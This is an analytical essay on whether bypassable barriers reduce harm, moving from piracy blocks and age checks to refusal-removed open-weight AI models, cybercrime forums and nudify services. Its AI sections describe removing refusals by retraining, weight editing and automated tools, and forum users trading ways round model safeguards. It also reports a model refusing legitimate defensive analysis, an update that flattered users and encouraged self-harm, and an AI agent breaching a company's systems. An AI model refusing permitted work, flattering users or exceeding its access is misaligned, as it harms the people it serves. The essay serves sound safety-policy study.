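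Part of the fall in visits to other piracy sites in 2014 is probably regression to the mean. Danaher and colleagues identified heavy users by their activity in the three months before the block, and some of those people would have pirated less afterwards anyway. Their visits were already falling before November, and the researchers make no claim about how much the block affected them. But the same bias would have lowered visits to other piracy sites in 2012, when visits to torrent sites rose, so it can't explain why blocking one site and blocking many had different results.

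The growth of legal streaming might explain some of that difference. Netflix had launched in Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay block, and the people in the 2012 data rarely visited any paid services. By 2013 legal streaming was more familiar, so users might have been more willing to switch to it even if the courts had again blocked only one site.

Danaher and colleagues' explanation is that blocking many sites makes piracy harder to find and learn. Someone who loses one site probably already knows another. If every site they know is blocked, they have to search for a new one and risk picking up malicious software. The 2013 results fit this explanation fairly well. Some of the blocked sites were lists of links to films held on file-storage sites. Visits to the storage sites fell even though they were still open, presumably because people could no longer find the links. Visits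 to torrent sites, which did not depend on these lists, did not fall. If people had simply become more afraid of enforcement, they should have used both kinds of site less.

Suppliers can also undo a block for everyone. Danaher and colleagues describe an earlier case in which the German link site Kino.to closed, new link sites replaced it, and legal viewing did not rise. The closure of Megaupload, which stored the pirated files themselves, raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. A new list of links is easy to make and serves every user, but a huge store of files is expensive to replace. As with coal gas, removing the files worked better than making them harder to reach.

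The British results cover only three months after each round of blocking, so users may have found new piracy sites later. The research programme behind the study receives gifts from the American film industry's trade association, though the researchers say they worked without outside control. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes similar results from Brazil and India between 2019 and 2021. Nobody had separately peer-reviewed that work, and it also followed people for only a few months.

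### Age checks and the sites that ignore them

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and many other American states have passed similar laws. Some large sites complied or withdrew from those states, while others ignored the laws. People could switch to sites that did not check ages, just as thieves could switch to older cars when steering locks were fitted only to new ones.

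Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google Trends, which tracks the popularity of search terms, to measure how searches changed after states passed age-verification laws. They compared each state with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without such a law, chosen to resemble it before the law passed. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site were 51 per cent lower than expected. Searches for the largest non-complying site were 48.1 per cent higher than expected, and those for VPNs were 23.6 per cent higher.

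The researchers registered their method in advance and reached consistent results across 3,200 estimates, so the shift in searches is well established. The laws' effect on total use is less clear. The paper says the laws probably reduced overall consumption, but one of its researchers, Zeve Sanderson, wrote on X that users "simply shift their habits", according to Reason.

Search data can't show whether total use fell, partly because Google Trends gives only relative figures, and the same percentage changes can lower or raise the total depending on how many searches each site started with. Suppose the complying site had 100 searches a day and the non-complying site had 50. After the changes that Lang and colleagues found, they would have 49 and 74, and the total would fall from 150 to 123. If the non-complying site had started with 150, it would end with 222, and the total would rise from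 250 to 271.

People can also reach a site without searching for it, and a search does not show how long they stay. Someone who uses a VPN may appear to be in another state, so their searches for the complying site would be missing from their own state's data even if they still visited it. Google Trends also does not give users' ages, although the laws are meant to protect children.

The published version of the study, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), addresses one of these objections by comparing searches with estimates of website traffic from 2020 to 2025. It finds that the two moved closely together, so searches are a reasonable guide to a site's popularity. However, that relationship may have changed once people had a reason to hide their location.

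VPN searches are especially hard to interpret. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found that they rose by 47 per cent in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks. People may have kept using VPNs after searches declined, because someone who has installed one does not need to search for it again.

Records of what people actually browsed give a better answer. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed individual users as 25 states brought in these laws and prominent sites, including Pornhub, restricted access for everyone there, adults included. Total time on adult sites fell by roughly 10 per cent. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites:

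- 50 were on sites that never restricted access
- 30 continued on the restricted sites through VPNs
- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones
- 10 were no longer spent on adult sites

The restrictions therefore applied to only 50 of the 100 hours. People kept 30 of those hours (60 per cent) by using a VPN and moved 10 to other sites, so only 10 were not replaced. If every site had complied and people had still kept 60 per cent of the restricted hours by using a VPN, up to 40 of the 100 hours would have been lost. But more people would then have had a reason to get a VPN.

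The total does not show whether children cut back more or less than adults, but it suggests how misleading the search data could be as a guide to time spent on unrestricted sites. By Brown and colleagues' figures, that time rose by a fifth, from 50 hours to 60, while Lang and colleagues found that searches for one such site rose by almost half.

In interviews for *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults' Psychosexual Responses*, some participants said they watched less pornography after Britain introduced age checks because the process was too much effort. Others used a VPN or foreign sites. Some of those who cut back were adults who could have passed the check, so inconvenience or embarrassment was enough to put them off.

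### What people did instead

The piracy blocks and the age-check laws both left other sites open. People who gave up on a blocked piracy site had a good legal service to turn to, but for many people deterred by age checks, the nearest substitute was the same kind of material on a site that ignored the law. A barrier can therefore still succeed when people can easily switch to something else, as long as the easiest remaining option is harmless, but it achieves little if that option is just as bad.

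Coverage also made a large difference, as the three rounds of piracy blocks showed. Barriers that only displayed a message worked best on people who had come across the material by chance, and there is little evidence that they changed anything beyond the next few clicks.

VPNs are the closest thing here to a shared bypass, because a company builds the service once and its customers need little skill to use it. Most of the affected hours continued through VPNs, but a fifth disappeared even though VPNs were widely available. This gives some support to the shared-bypass claim. However, Brown and colleagues measured time spent rather than harm, and the hours that disappeared may have belonged mostly to the people who cared least about keeping them.

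## Refusal training on open-weight AI models

Someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model and shares the result lets other users bypass the safeguard without doing the work themselves, as a VPN company does for its customers. Removing the refusals now takes little skill or money. Researchers have counted thousands of refusal-removed models and identified the accounts that copy them, but they know much less about who uses the copies and for what. The largest study of behaviour, which covers cybercrime forums, concludes that safeguards hold novices back, but its strongest evidence comes from models that companies run on their own servers, not from models people download.

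### How many refusal-removed models there are

Three recent studies searched Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. The newest, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for telltale words and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It identified 3,471 original refusal-removed models, 8,164 repackaged copies and 547 blends of refusal-removed models with others.

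*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models on the site by July 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) analysed 8,608 repositories, the folders in which people publish models.

These totals are similar but count different things. Lin and colleagues included any model without proper safeguards, whether somebody had removed them or the developer had never added any. Their ten most downloaded models include three that never had refusals to remove. The developer of the top model, which has nearly 20 million downloads, published it without moderation. The other two had been on the site since March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

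People can get around models that refuse by using one that never did, so such models reduce the coverage of refusal training. But their popularity isn't evidence of demand for copies of models with refusals removed. The ten most downloaded models account for about 85 million of the roughly 179 million downloads in the study, so a few well-known models can dominate any total.

10a Labs used a definition closer to the one that matters here, because it counted only models that somebody had deliberately altered. But it used GPT-5 to sort the models and nobody checked a sample of the decisions, so the number of mistakes among the 3,471 originals is unknown. Lin and colleagues did check their classifier, which agreed with people's labels about 99 per cent of the time, and all 84 of the "uncensored" models they tested were uncensored.

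The tests also give some idea of how well removal works. Lin and colleagues asked each model 55 harmful questions and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer.

| What somebody did to the model | Questions answered before | Questions answered after |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained it on harmful or refusal-free text | 21% | 78% |
| Edited its weights directly | 13% | 68% |
| Compressed a model that was already uncensored | 72% | 68% |

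The original models already answered between an eighth and a fifth of the harmful questions, and the altered ones still failed to answer a quarter to a third. Sokhansanj's tests of 20 altered models gave a similar answer rate, which 10a Labs reports as 74 per cent. The last row matters most for redistribution, because people compress models to make them small enough for home computers. Compression hardly changes how often an altered model refuses, so a person who downloads a compressed copy gets nearly the full effect of the alteration.

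Lin and colleagues had two other AI models rate the replies for harmfulness. The altered models scored above 4 out of 5 on average, compared with just under 2 for models with their safeguards intact. The ratings measure how harmful an answer looks, so a high score does not establish that anybody could act on the answer.

### A few accounts make most of the copies

At least 1,055 accounts have published an original refusal-removed model, and 61 per cent of them published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, and 10a Labs found that three accounts made 52 per cent of all the repackaged copies. The largest of the three made 2,905 copies and takes requests from other users. Most people who remove refusals do not repackage models, and most repackagers use models from which someone else has removed the refusals.

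Each original had 2.4 copies on average, but those from popular producers had far more. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals averaged about two.

This resembles the methamphetamine trade before 1995, when a few companies supplied the ingredients and closing some of them caused a shortage. 10a Labs similarly argues that action against a few repackagers would affect availability more than action against the many producers. Unlike the ingredients, however, a saved copy of a model isn't used up.

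One of the three largest accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that the account's models persist elsewhere, but does not report how many, or whether fewer people used such models afterwards. Data on use would have made the disappearance a useful natural experiment, like the removal of the barriers on Auckland's Grafton Bridge.

Other hosting sites would have made up for some of the loss. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five such sites. They did not find the rest on any of the five, so deleting models from the main site may still make many of them harder to get. But new copies are easy to make, and Hugging Face offers a service that compresses models, so other accounts could probably replace most of what was lost.

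### Automation and ease of installation

In late 2025, somebody released software that automates the removal of refusals. People published about 89 original refusal-removed models a month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to 1,055 or more.

The software was probably responsible for most of this growth, but not all of it. It accounted for 54 per cent of originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout, it produced about 183 models a month, leaving about 155 made by other or unrecorded methods, well above the earlier average of 89. Production may already have been rising during the 22 months that average covers. Some producers may also have used the software without mentioning it, since about a fifth of all the originals have no information about the method.

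People can download a model whose refusals have already been removed, so making removal easier does not by itself mean that more people will use such models. Automating removal should mostly increase the number of these models, and the number of users should depend more on how easy the models are to find and install.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend models with their refusals removed. People created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began to speed up in mid-2025, about when a popular service for installing models on home computers became well established and several months before the removal software appeared. Of the applications, 43 per cent mention this service in their instructions, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from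 Hugging Face.

The choice of model follows the same pattern. One family of refusal-removed models powers 30 per cent of the applications, largely because the installation service offers it by default. Models from the producer whose originals had about 1,800 copies power only 7 per cent.

However, the installation service made every open-weight model easier to run, including those that still refuse. Applications built on ordinary models probably multiplied too, and 10a Labs does not compare their growth with that of applications built on models with their refusals removed. Its figures therefore show that more people were building on the latter, but not that interest in them grew faster than interest in running AI at home.

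More than half of the models Sokhansanj identified were in a format designed for consumer hardware, but the most downloaded were full-size versions, which usually need more powerful machines. Some of those downloads may have come from repackagers, researchers or companies. If most of the demand came from people with ordinary laptops, we would expect the models in the consumer format to be downloaded most.

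### What people build with them

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. This category covers hacking, fraud, malware and content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include much that harms nobody. The company called the other 75 per cent ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37 per cent of all applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16 per cent each. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

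In an earlier search, Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications. They had two security professionals read through 1,045 GitHub repositories, of which 229 were applications built on uncensored models. They judged 14 of the 229, or 6 per cent, to be malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, and most of the 229 appeared to have benign purposes. If 6 per cent of the applications 10a Labs found were malicious, there would be about 100 instead of 411.

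Some of the difference may be real, because 10a Labs' search ran later and reached more projects. The definitions also differ. Both an attacker and the company that owns a network can use a program that looks for weaknesses in it, and GPT-5 inferred the intended use from a description. Nobody checked these classifications, so the 25 per cent figure is best treated as a rough indication.

Few of these projects seem to have many users. GitHub users can star a project, much like bookmarking it, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. Stars are a poor measure of use, but a widely used program normally has far more than seven.

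Commercial websites probably reach more people, because customers do not have to install anything. Lin and colleagues confirmed 52 that ran on uncensored models. Thirty-seven offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users, and at least 183 people in its chat forum said they had paid to subscribe. It reserved its stronger models, including GPT-4, for more expensive plans. About 70 per cent of the 52 sites also offered closed models or models with their safeguards intact, so the lack of refusals was not the only reason customers used them.

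Similarly, 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention Telegram, where anybody who can send a message can use the model. For these users, *f* is close to zero, because they only need to hear about the application and trust it.

Much of this demand is for sexual content rather than help with crime. About 30 per cent of the models in Lin and colleagues' study suit erotic role-play, according to the models' descriptions, and about 4 per cent suit offensive cybersecurity. Some of the sexual material is seriously harmful, and users of the role-play site had tried to get round its rules against child abuse scenarios. But a refusal that stops an adult from writing lawful erotica prevents no harm, and the supply figures also reflect demand from people who wanted to avoid such refusals.

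### Why these counts do not give the number of misusers

To know how much harm refusal training prevents, we would need to know how many people misuse models and how many give up. The number who succeed with a refusal-removed model is roughly:

misusers = people who want to × share who find a copy × share who get it running × share who get useful help

The supply studies show that a person who looks for a copy can probably find one. They do not measure how many people look, and they cannot provide any information about people who stopped after a refusal.

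A repository count mostly reflects the habits of people who publish models. The largest repackager accounts for nearly a quarter of the repositories 10a Labs counted. If that account had compressed twice as many models last year, the total would have risen sharply even if no one new had misused a model.

Download counts reflect use more closely, but they can overstate it, since a program that fetches a new copy whenever it starts can add thousands of downloads for one person. They can also understate it, because one download can supply a website with thousands of customers, and copies shared privately are not counted. Averages are particularly uninformative. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, yet only about 8 per cent of the models had more than 10,000.

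*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that no one can watch what people do with a model after they download it. Evidence of how people use these models is therefore mostly anecdotal. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions several people on X who said they had used models with their refusals removed to make pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives for an attack. The explosives claim is alarming if true, but a chat-room boast is weak evidence that the model helped.

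Demonstrations are similarly limited because they can show what a model will answer, but not how many people ask for such answers. WYSU (2026) reports that in April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration that featured models whose refusals had been removed.

### What happened on cybercrime forums

Cybercrime forums offer a more direct view of behaviour. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of these forums for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

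They read about 3,200 of these closely. Six hundred came from random samples, half of them spread across topics, and an AI model picked the rest because they seemed to concern AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The AI's selection was badly unrepresentative. It was full of long conversations about coding, but in the random samples people more often used AI for spam websites, romance scams and other small money-making schemes.

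Unrestricted chatbots, which sellers advertised as "Dark AI", attracted a lot of interest until early 2024. People asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence that novices had successfully used these products to learn or to build working tools. Many reviewers said the products were not very useful. The apparent developers of one product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot running on a model anyone could download. Hughes and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 160 threads, which found very little successful use of such products.

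Forum users then turned to getting round the safeguards on mainstream models. This was fairly easy at first, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Hughes and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that safeguards add friction for novices and make it harder to use AI for crime on a large scale. They also say safeguards "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

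The researchers added a later sample that ran to July 2026, when AI models had become much better at writing code. Many more forum users were using AI to program, mostly with a hosted model and for ordinary tasks such as building websites. Getting round safeguards was still a major concern, and the methods had become more elaborate. Skilled users benefited most. Newcomers complained that they could not get anything useful, and some who finished a project could not make money from it.

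These forums are open to anyone, so the study may miss professional criminals, private groups and people who have moved to Telegram or Discord. People who found a profitable use for AI would also have reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a successful method would normally lead to a visible market in tools and guides, as earlier methods did. This argument is good for ordinary cybercrime but weaker for someone planning a single serious attack, who has nothing to sell.

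Lin and colleagues did find the beginnings of such a market. They identified 32 listings involving uncensored models in three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative at home. There were few listings, but a single guide can lower *f* for every novice who reads it.

### Hosted models and downloaded ones

The complaints about methods that stopped working within a week are the strongest evidence that safeguards hindered these users, but those complaints are about hosted models. A company that learns of a way around its safeguards can block it for every customer the same day. It can also suspend accounts, and the forums have a busy trade in replacements. A developer can't do either for a model that people have downloaded, so a method that gets past its refusal training today will still work on the same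 copy in ten years.

Forum users had noticed this. As hosted models became harder to manipulate, the discussion moved towards offline open models, which Hughes and colleagues describe as "frozen in time". This is displacement from a maintained barrier to one that nobody can maintain. The users who moved found that the offline models were slower and much less capable, and that they required expensive equipment.

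The study therefore shows friction on open-weight models, but little of it seems to come from refusals. Most of the complaints in these threads would have been the same without refusal training. For example, a model that runs slowly on a cheap computer would run just as slowly if its developer had never taught it to refuse.

The forums provide slight evidence in favour of refusal training. People there were swapping ways to get round the refusals in downloaded models when Hugging Face already had thousands of copies without refusals. Some of them presumably did not know about those copies or did not trust them, so a shared bypass can exist for years without reaching everybody who would want it. In this case, not using those copies made little difference, because the methods people were swapping worked.

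People who had an unrestricted "Dark AI" model still achieved very little with it, so refusals can't have been their main obstacle. Novices could already get ready-made scripts that worked better, so the benefit *b* of asking an AI in the earlier model was low for them, with or without a refusal. Skilled users gained more, but mostly from help with ordinary programming, which no model refuses. Refusals can therefore stop many requests and still prevent little crime if those requests would not have led to crime anyway.

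That may not stay true as open models improve. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, though the gap may since have grown or shrunk. If it is still that size, open models will be able to do a given dangerous task within a year of the first closed model that can, so their weakness is only a temporary barrier.

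People using their own computers face a longer delay, because the best open models are usually too large to run on those machines. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of the refusal-removed models and copies had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. This helps explain why forum users found offline models so much worse even though the leading open models were less than a year behind. A website that runs a larger model for its customers removes most of that difference.

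### Sexual images made without consent

Image generators show the difference between high and low effort more clearly. In 2023, a forum user offered to turn any photograph of a woman into a nude for $1, or 50 photographs for $40. Sellers of these "nudify" services use AI models with safeguards that are weak or that they have learned to bypass. Customers need no skill and only have to send a photograph and pay.

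Hughes and colleagues argue that such services show that safeguards were at least partly working, because few people would pay if anybody could make the images with a free mainstream tool. This is reasonable, but the services also show how little protection remained. As with blocked websites, the protection depends on the easiest way around the safeguard, which here is paying for a service.

Learning to alter a model might take a novice several days. Once someone else has altered one and charges a dollar, the customer's *f* falls to a dollar plus the trouble of finding the seller. That may still deter a teenager acting on a whim, but it would not deter someone who has decided to humiliate a particular person.

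In early 2026, an even easier route appeared that required no altered model, seller or technical knowledge. Grok, the AI model on the social network X, had an image generator that its owner promoted as having very few restrictions on sexual content. People used it to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent, which led to calls to ban the platform.

Hughes and colleagues contrast the two cases to show that even a weak safeguard limits the scale of abuse. The contrast is persuasive, although they don't count the images in either case. Grok also differed from the paid services in more than its safeguards. It was part of a social network, where the photographs were already online and users could publish the results at once. That convenience caused some of the harm, and a downloadable model with no refusals would not have provided it.

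Grok is also a hosted model, so the episode is better evidence about what happens when a company leaves out a barrier than about what happens when someone else can remove one. It supports the opportunity claim, and it also supports the weak-barrier claim if the paid services produced far fewer images, which seems likely.

Safeguards have a much worse record against committed offenders. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hughes and colleagues cite research on dark-web forums in which offenders retrained models for this purpose. The need to alter a model did not stop these offenders, who had a strong motive and other people to learn from.

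Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring the friction more directly by tracking what the paid services charge. If developers make their models harder to misuse, sellers have to work harder and the price should rise. Researchers learned about the supply of methamphetamine from its price in a similar way.

A price can change for other reasons, though. Cheaper computing or more competition between sellers would lower it even if the safeguards were improving. Researchers could allow for this by comparing it with the price of lawful custom images:

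change due to safeguards ≈ change in price of abusive images − change in price of comparable lawful images

If lawful images became 50 per cent cheaper over two years and abusive ones only 20 per cent cheaper, the difference would suggest that abusive images had become relatively harder to supply. Police action against sellers could have the same effect, so the researchers would also need to track arrests, as well as any mainstream tools that produce abusive images for free. While Grok was doing so, the effective price for most people was close to zero, whatever forum sellers charged.

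## Which conditions carry over to open-weight models

Nobody has measured how much harm refusal training on open-weight models prevents, so its defenders argue by analogy with barriers whose effects are better known. Their argument depends on how similar the cases are.

### The front-door argument

A burglar can climb through a window, so in theory a lock on the front door should make no difference, yet most people believe that locks prevent a good deal of crime. Some defenders of refusal training say the same about refusals. They argue that most people who want to do harm are not very motivated, and that even most of those who attempt mass killings are incompetent and put in little effort. The argument has five premises:

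1. Most people who might misuse a model have weak or brief motives.
2. A refusal makes many of them give up, even if they could get around it.
3. Those who give up do not cause the same harm by another route.
4. Their attempts would have caused a large share of the total harm.
5. All of this remains true after someone else has removed the refusals and shared the result.

If all five are true, refusal training prevents a large share of the harm even though it stops nobody who is determined.

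The front-door comparison supports at most the first three premises. A burglar who breaks a window gets into one house and leaves every other lock working, so the comparison has no bearing on the fifth premise. A householder also wants the lock to hold, whereas someone who runs an open-weight model at home is both the householder and the possible burglar, and can remove the model's refusals with nobody watching.

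Altered copies are easy to share, and models small enough for a laptop may become quite capable within a couple of years. Defenders of refusals can accept both points, but they claim that refusals still prevent ordinary harm in the meantime.

Critics have two replies. One is that people who give up easily do only minor harm, which is worth accepting in return for models that do what their users ask. This is a dispute about the fourth premise and about how much weight to give to rare disasters.

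The other reply is that developers could leave refusals out and instead supply a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers. A company that runs the model for its customers can keep the classifier on. But a person who downloads the model can leave the classifier off, so it is an even weaker safeguard than refusal training, at least until somebody shares a copy of the model with refusals removed.

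### Six conditions

The earlier cases suggest six conditions that help a barrier reduce harm even if people can bypass it, though no case clearly meets all six.

| Case | Motives are weak or brief | Each person must cross the barrier anew | Most routes are covered | Substitutes are harder or less harmful | Harm is spread over many weak attempts | The barrier can be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
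| Coal gas | Often brief | Nobody could cross it | Gas yes, other methods no | For many people | Yes | No need |
| Paracetamol packs | Often brief | Yes | Most shops, but not other methods | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Bridge barriers | Often brief | Yes | No | For some people | Yes | Yes |
| Speed bumps | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Car locks | Mixed | Yes, until a method spreads | Only after many years | Not while unprotected cars are common | Partly | Slowly |
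| Methamphetamine controls | No | No | Bulk supply in 1995, but not retail | No | No | Yes, with new controls |
| Website blocks and age checks | Mixed | Not with a VPN | Only in the wider piracy blocks | Piracy yes, pornography no | Yes | Yes |
| Refusals in open-weight models | Mixed | No | No | Depends on the misuse | Depends on the misuse | Not in downloaded copies |

Most of the cases with the best evidence of a benefit, such as speed bumps, have "yes" in the second column. Refusal training has "no", so it is more like methamphetamine controls and age checks than the barriers its defenders usually cite.

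The evidence on the motives of people who misuse AI is indirect. In the Australian trial of warnings before a pornography site, the most effective message deterred about one man in four, though anyone could dismiss it with a click. Some misuse of AI models is probably just as casual. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate may lose interest within hours, though a fraudster's motive will last longer. No study has followed people after a model refused them, so the share of misusers with weak motives is unknown.

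Coverage is poor because people can switch to models that refuse less. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* gives an example from the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which an AI agent gained access to some of the company's data and credentials. When a commercially hosted model refused on safety grounds to analyse records of the attack, staff did the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The refusal prevented no harm, since Hugging Face was defending itself, but an attacker could have switched models in the same way.

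Coverage may be better for tasks that only the most capable open-weight models can do. If only three models can help with a dangerous task and all three refuse, nobody can get that help from a model until someone alters one of them or releases a fourth that will help. Refusals should therefore matter most soon after a new ability appears, and less as more models gain it.

The fourth condition is what people do after a refusal. Many of the novices on cybercrime forums could instead get ready-made scripts that worked better than anything an AI model gave them. For sexual images, the substitute was often a paid service, which takes a little money and effort to use.

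Gomes (2026) warns in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that controls could have a worse result by pushing people to places where nobody can see what they are doing. The argument concerns restrictions on access to AI in general. Its evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

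These examples show that displacement happens but not how much. The value of the smuggled chips does not show how many other buyers the export controls stopped, and an employee who uses a banned chatbot to write a memo is not misusing it in the sense meant here. The warning does apply to refusals in one respect, because a person who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company can be monitored, and a refusal may lead them to install an altered copy at home, where they cannot be monitored.

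Whether harm is spread over many weak attempts depends on the type of misuse. Spam, harassment and fake nudes involve many people who each do limited damage, while a successful biological attack could do more damage than all of them combined. Bengio and colleagues report that AI use in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Without such data, nobody can say what share of the total harm comes from people whom a refusal might stop.

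The last condition, repair, clearly fails for copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

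A developer can give its next model better safeguards, and people may switch to that model because it is more capable, much as cars with steering locks slowly replaced cars without them. But owners scrap old cars as they rust, while an old model keeps working as well as it ever did.

### One removal that serves everyone

The most serious objection to the front-door argument is that one skilled person can remove the refusals for everyone else. The argument assumes that most misusers are unskilled, but that matters little if they no longer need the skill.

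Defenders can reply that someone who wants to misuse a copy from a public website must first learn that such copies exist, choose one, trust it and get it running. Distrust is reasonable, since Casper and colleagues note that when several people handle a model in turn, any of them can add harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. If there were three obstacles and half of the people who reached each one got past it, only one in eight would get past all three.

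That calculation probably overstates the protection, because the obstacles are not independent. A person who knows where to find altered models is also more likely to know how to install one. If the half who pass the first obstacle are all comfortable with computers, most of them may also pass the other two, and the share who succeed would then be much closer to a half than to an eighth.

Most of these obstacles would also exist without refusal training, which adds only the difference between using the original and using an altered copy:

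friction due to refusals = effort to find and use an altered copy − effort to use the original

Getting around refusals may take only one extra download for someone who already runs models at home. It takes more effort for someone who uses an open-weight model through an ordinary website, who would have to find a different service or learn to run a model themselves. Refusal training on open-weight models may therefore have most of its effect on people who never download a model.

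Hosting services that offer altered models weaken even that protection, because their customers only have to hear about the service, trust it and perhaps pay. But the police or a payment company can act against a service's operator, so access to an altered model through a service is easier to cut off than access to a file that thousands of people have saved.

Two earlier cases give a rough guide to what happens after a bypass is shared. Theft claims on the most exposed Hyundais and Kias rose more than tenfold once videos showed how to steal them, even though each thief still had to find a car and risk arrest. When American states introduced age checks, people spent a fifth less time on the restricted sites, although anybody could get a VPN. Some friction can therefore remain after a bypass is shared, but in the car case it was too weak to prevent a surge in theft.

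### An invented example

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on who causes the harm. Suppose that without refusals, 1,000 casual misusers would each cause 1 unit of harm, and 10 skilled ones would each cause 100 units. The total is 2,000 units, half from each group.

Refusals stop half of the casual misusers and none of the skilled ones. Of the harm they stop, 40 per cent returns by other routes, such as a search engine or another model. The harm prevented is:

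1,000 × 1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 300 units

That is 15 per cent of the total. The next table changes two assumptions. The first change adds another actor, who causes 10,000 units of harm and is not stopped by refusals. The second assumes that easy access to altered copies cuts the share of casual misusers stopped from half to a tenth.

| Assumptions | Harm without refusals | Harm prevented | Share prevented |
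|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| One further actor causing 10,000 units | 12,000 | 300 | 2.5% |
| Easy copies, no further actor | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| Easy copies and the further actor | 12,000 | 60 | 0.5% |

The two changes lower the percentage by similar amounts, but only easy copies eliminate most of the benefit. With the additional actor, refusals still prevent 300 units, so they are just as useful even though the percentage is lower. A decision about whether to keep refusal training should depend on the number of units prevented and what it takes to prevent them, while the percentage matters more for deciding whether refusals are enough.

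Refusals also block some innocent requests. If 10,000 ordinary users each lose 0.01 units this way, the total loss is 100 units. Refusals are then worth having in the original example, where they prevent 300 units of harm, but not when copies that don't refuse are easy to get, where they prevent only 60. The second case is slightly better than these figures suggest, because ordinary users can also switch to the copies and avoid part of the loss.

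The example also assumes that refusals have no effect on the actor who causes 10,000 units, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. If refusals made that attack just 3 percentage points less likely, they would prevent an expected 300 units, as much as they prevent among all the casual misusers. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe therefore needs good reason to think that refusals have almost no effect on such actors, not just that refusals would usually fail to stop them.

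Timing also matters because each new model starts without any altered copies. Suppose people use a model for a year, easily available altered copies appear after one month, and harm is spread evenly over the year. Refusals would prevent harm at a rate of 300 units a year for the first month and 60 units a year for the other eleven, for a total of 80 units, or 4 per cent of the original 2,000. If the copies took six months to appear, refusals would prevent 180 units, or 9 per cent. Strengthening a safeguard can therefore be worthwhile even if someone eventually removes it, as long as the removal is delayed.

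The age-check result is one possible guide to how much harm refusals might prevent. If they prevented a fifth of the casual harm in this invented example, even after altered copies were available, that would be 200 units, or 10 per cent of the total. But the age-check result came from time spent on pornography sites, and there is no particular reason to expect misuse of AI to respond in the same way.

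### Where the experts disagree

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) takes a middle position, that safeguards hinder casual misusers more than determined ones. It makes no policy recommendations, so it does not address whether there are enough casual misusers to justify the effort.

Developers do worry about unskilled users. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Casual and catastrophic misuse overlap here, because a novice who might be put off by a refusal might also, with enough help, do a great deal of damage.

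Casper, Bengio and colleagues are more pessimistic about stopping a determined person but see value in delaying them. They write that somebody can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data. The practical aim of research on stronger safeguards is therefore to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". Whether the work is onerous enough depends on the first person to do it, because everyone after them can use the modified model.

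Sceptics think the model is usually the wrong place for a safeguard. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made this case in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. Their main argument is that a model lacks the context that makes a request harmful. For example, a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link, may read like any other work email with a deadline. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

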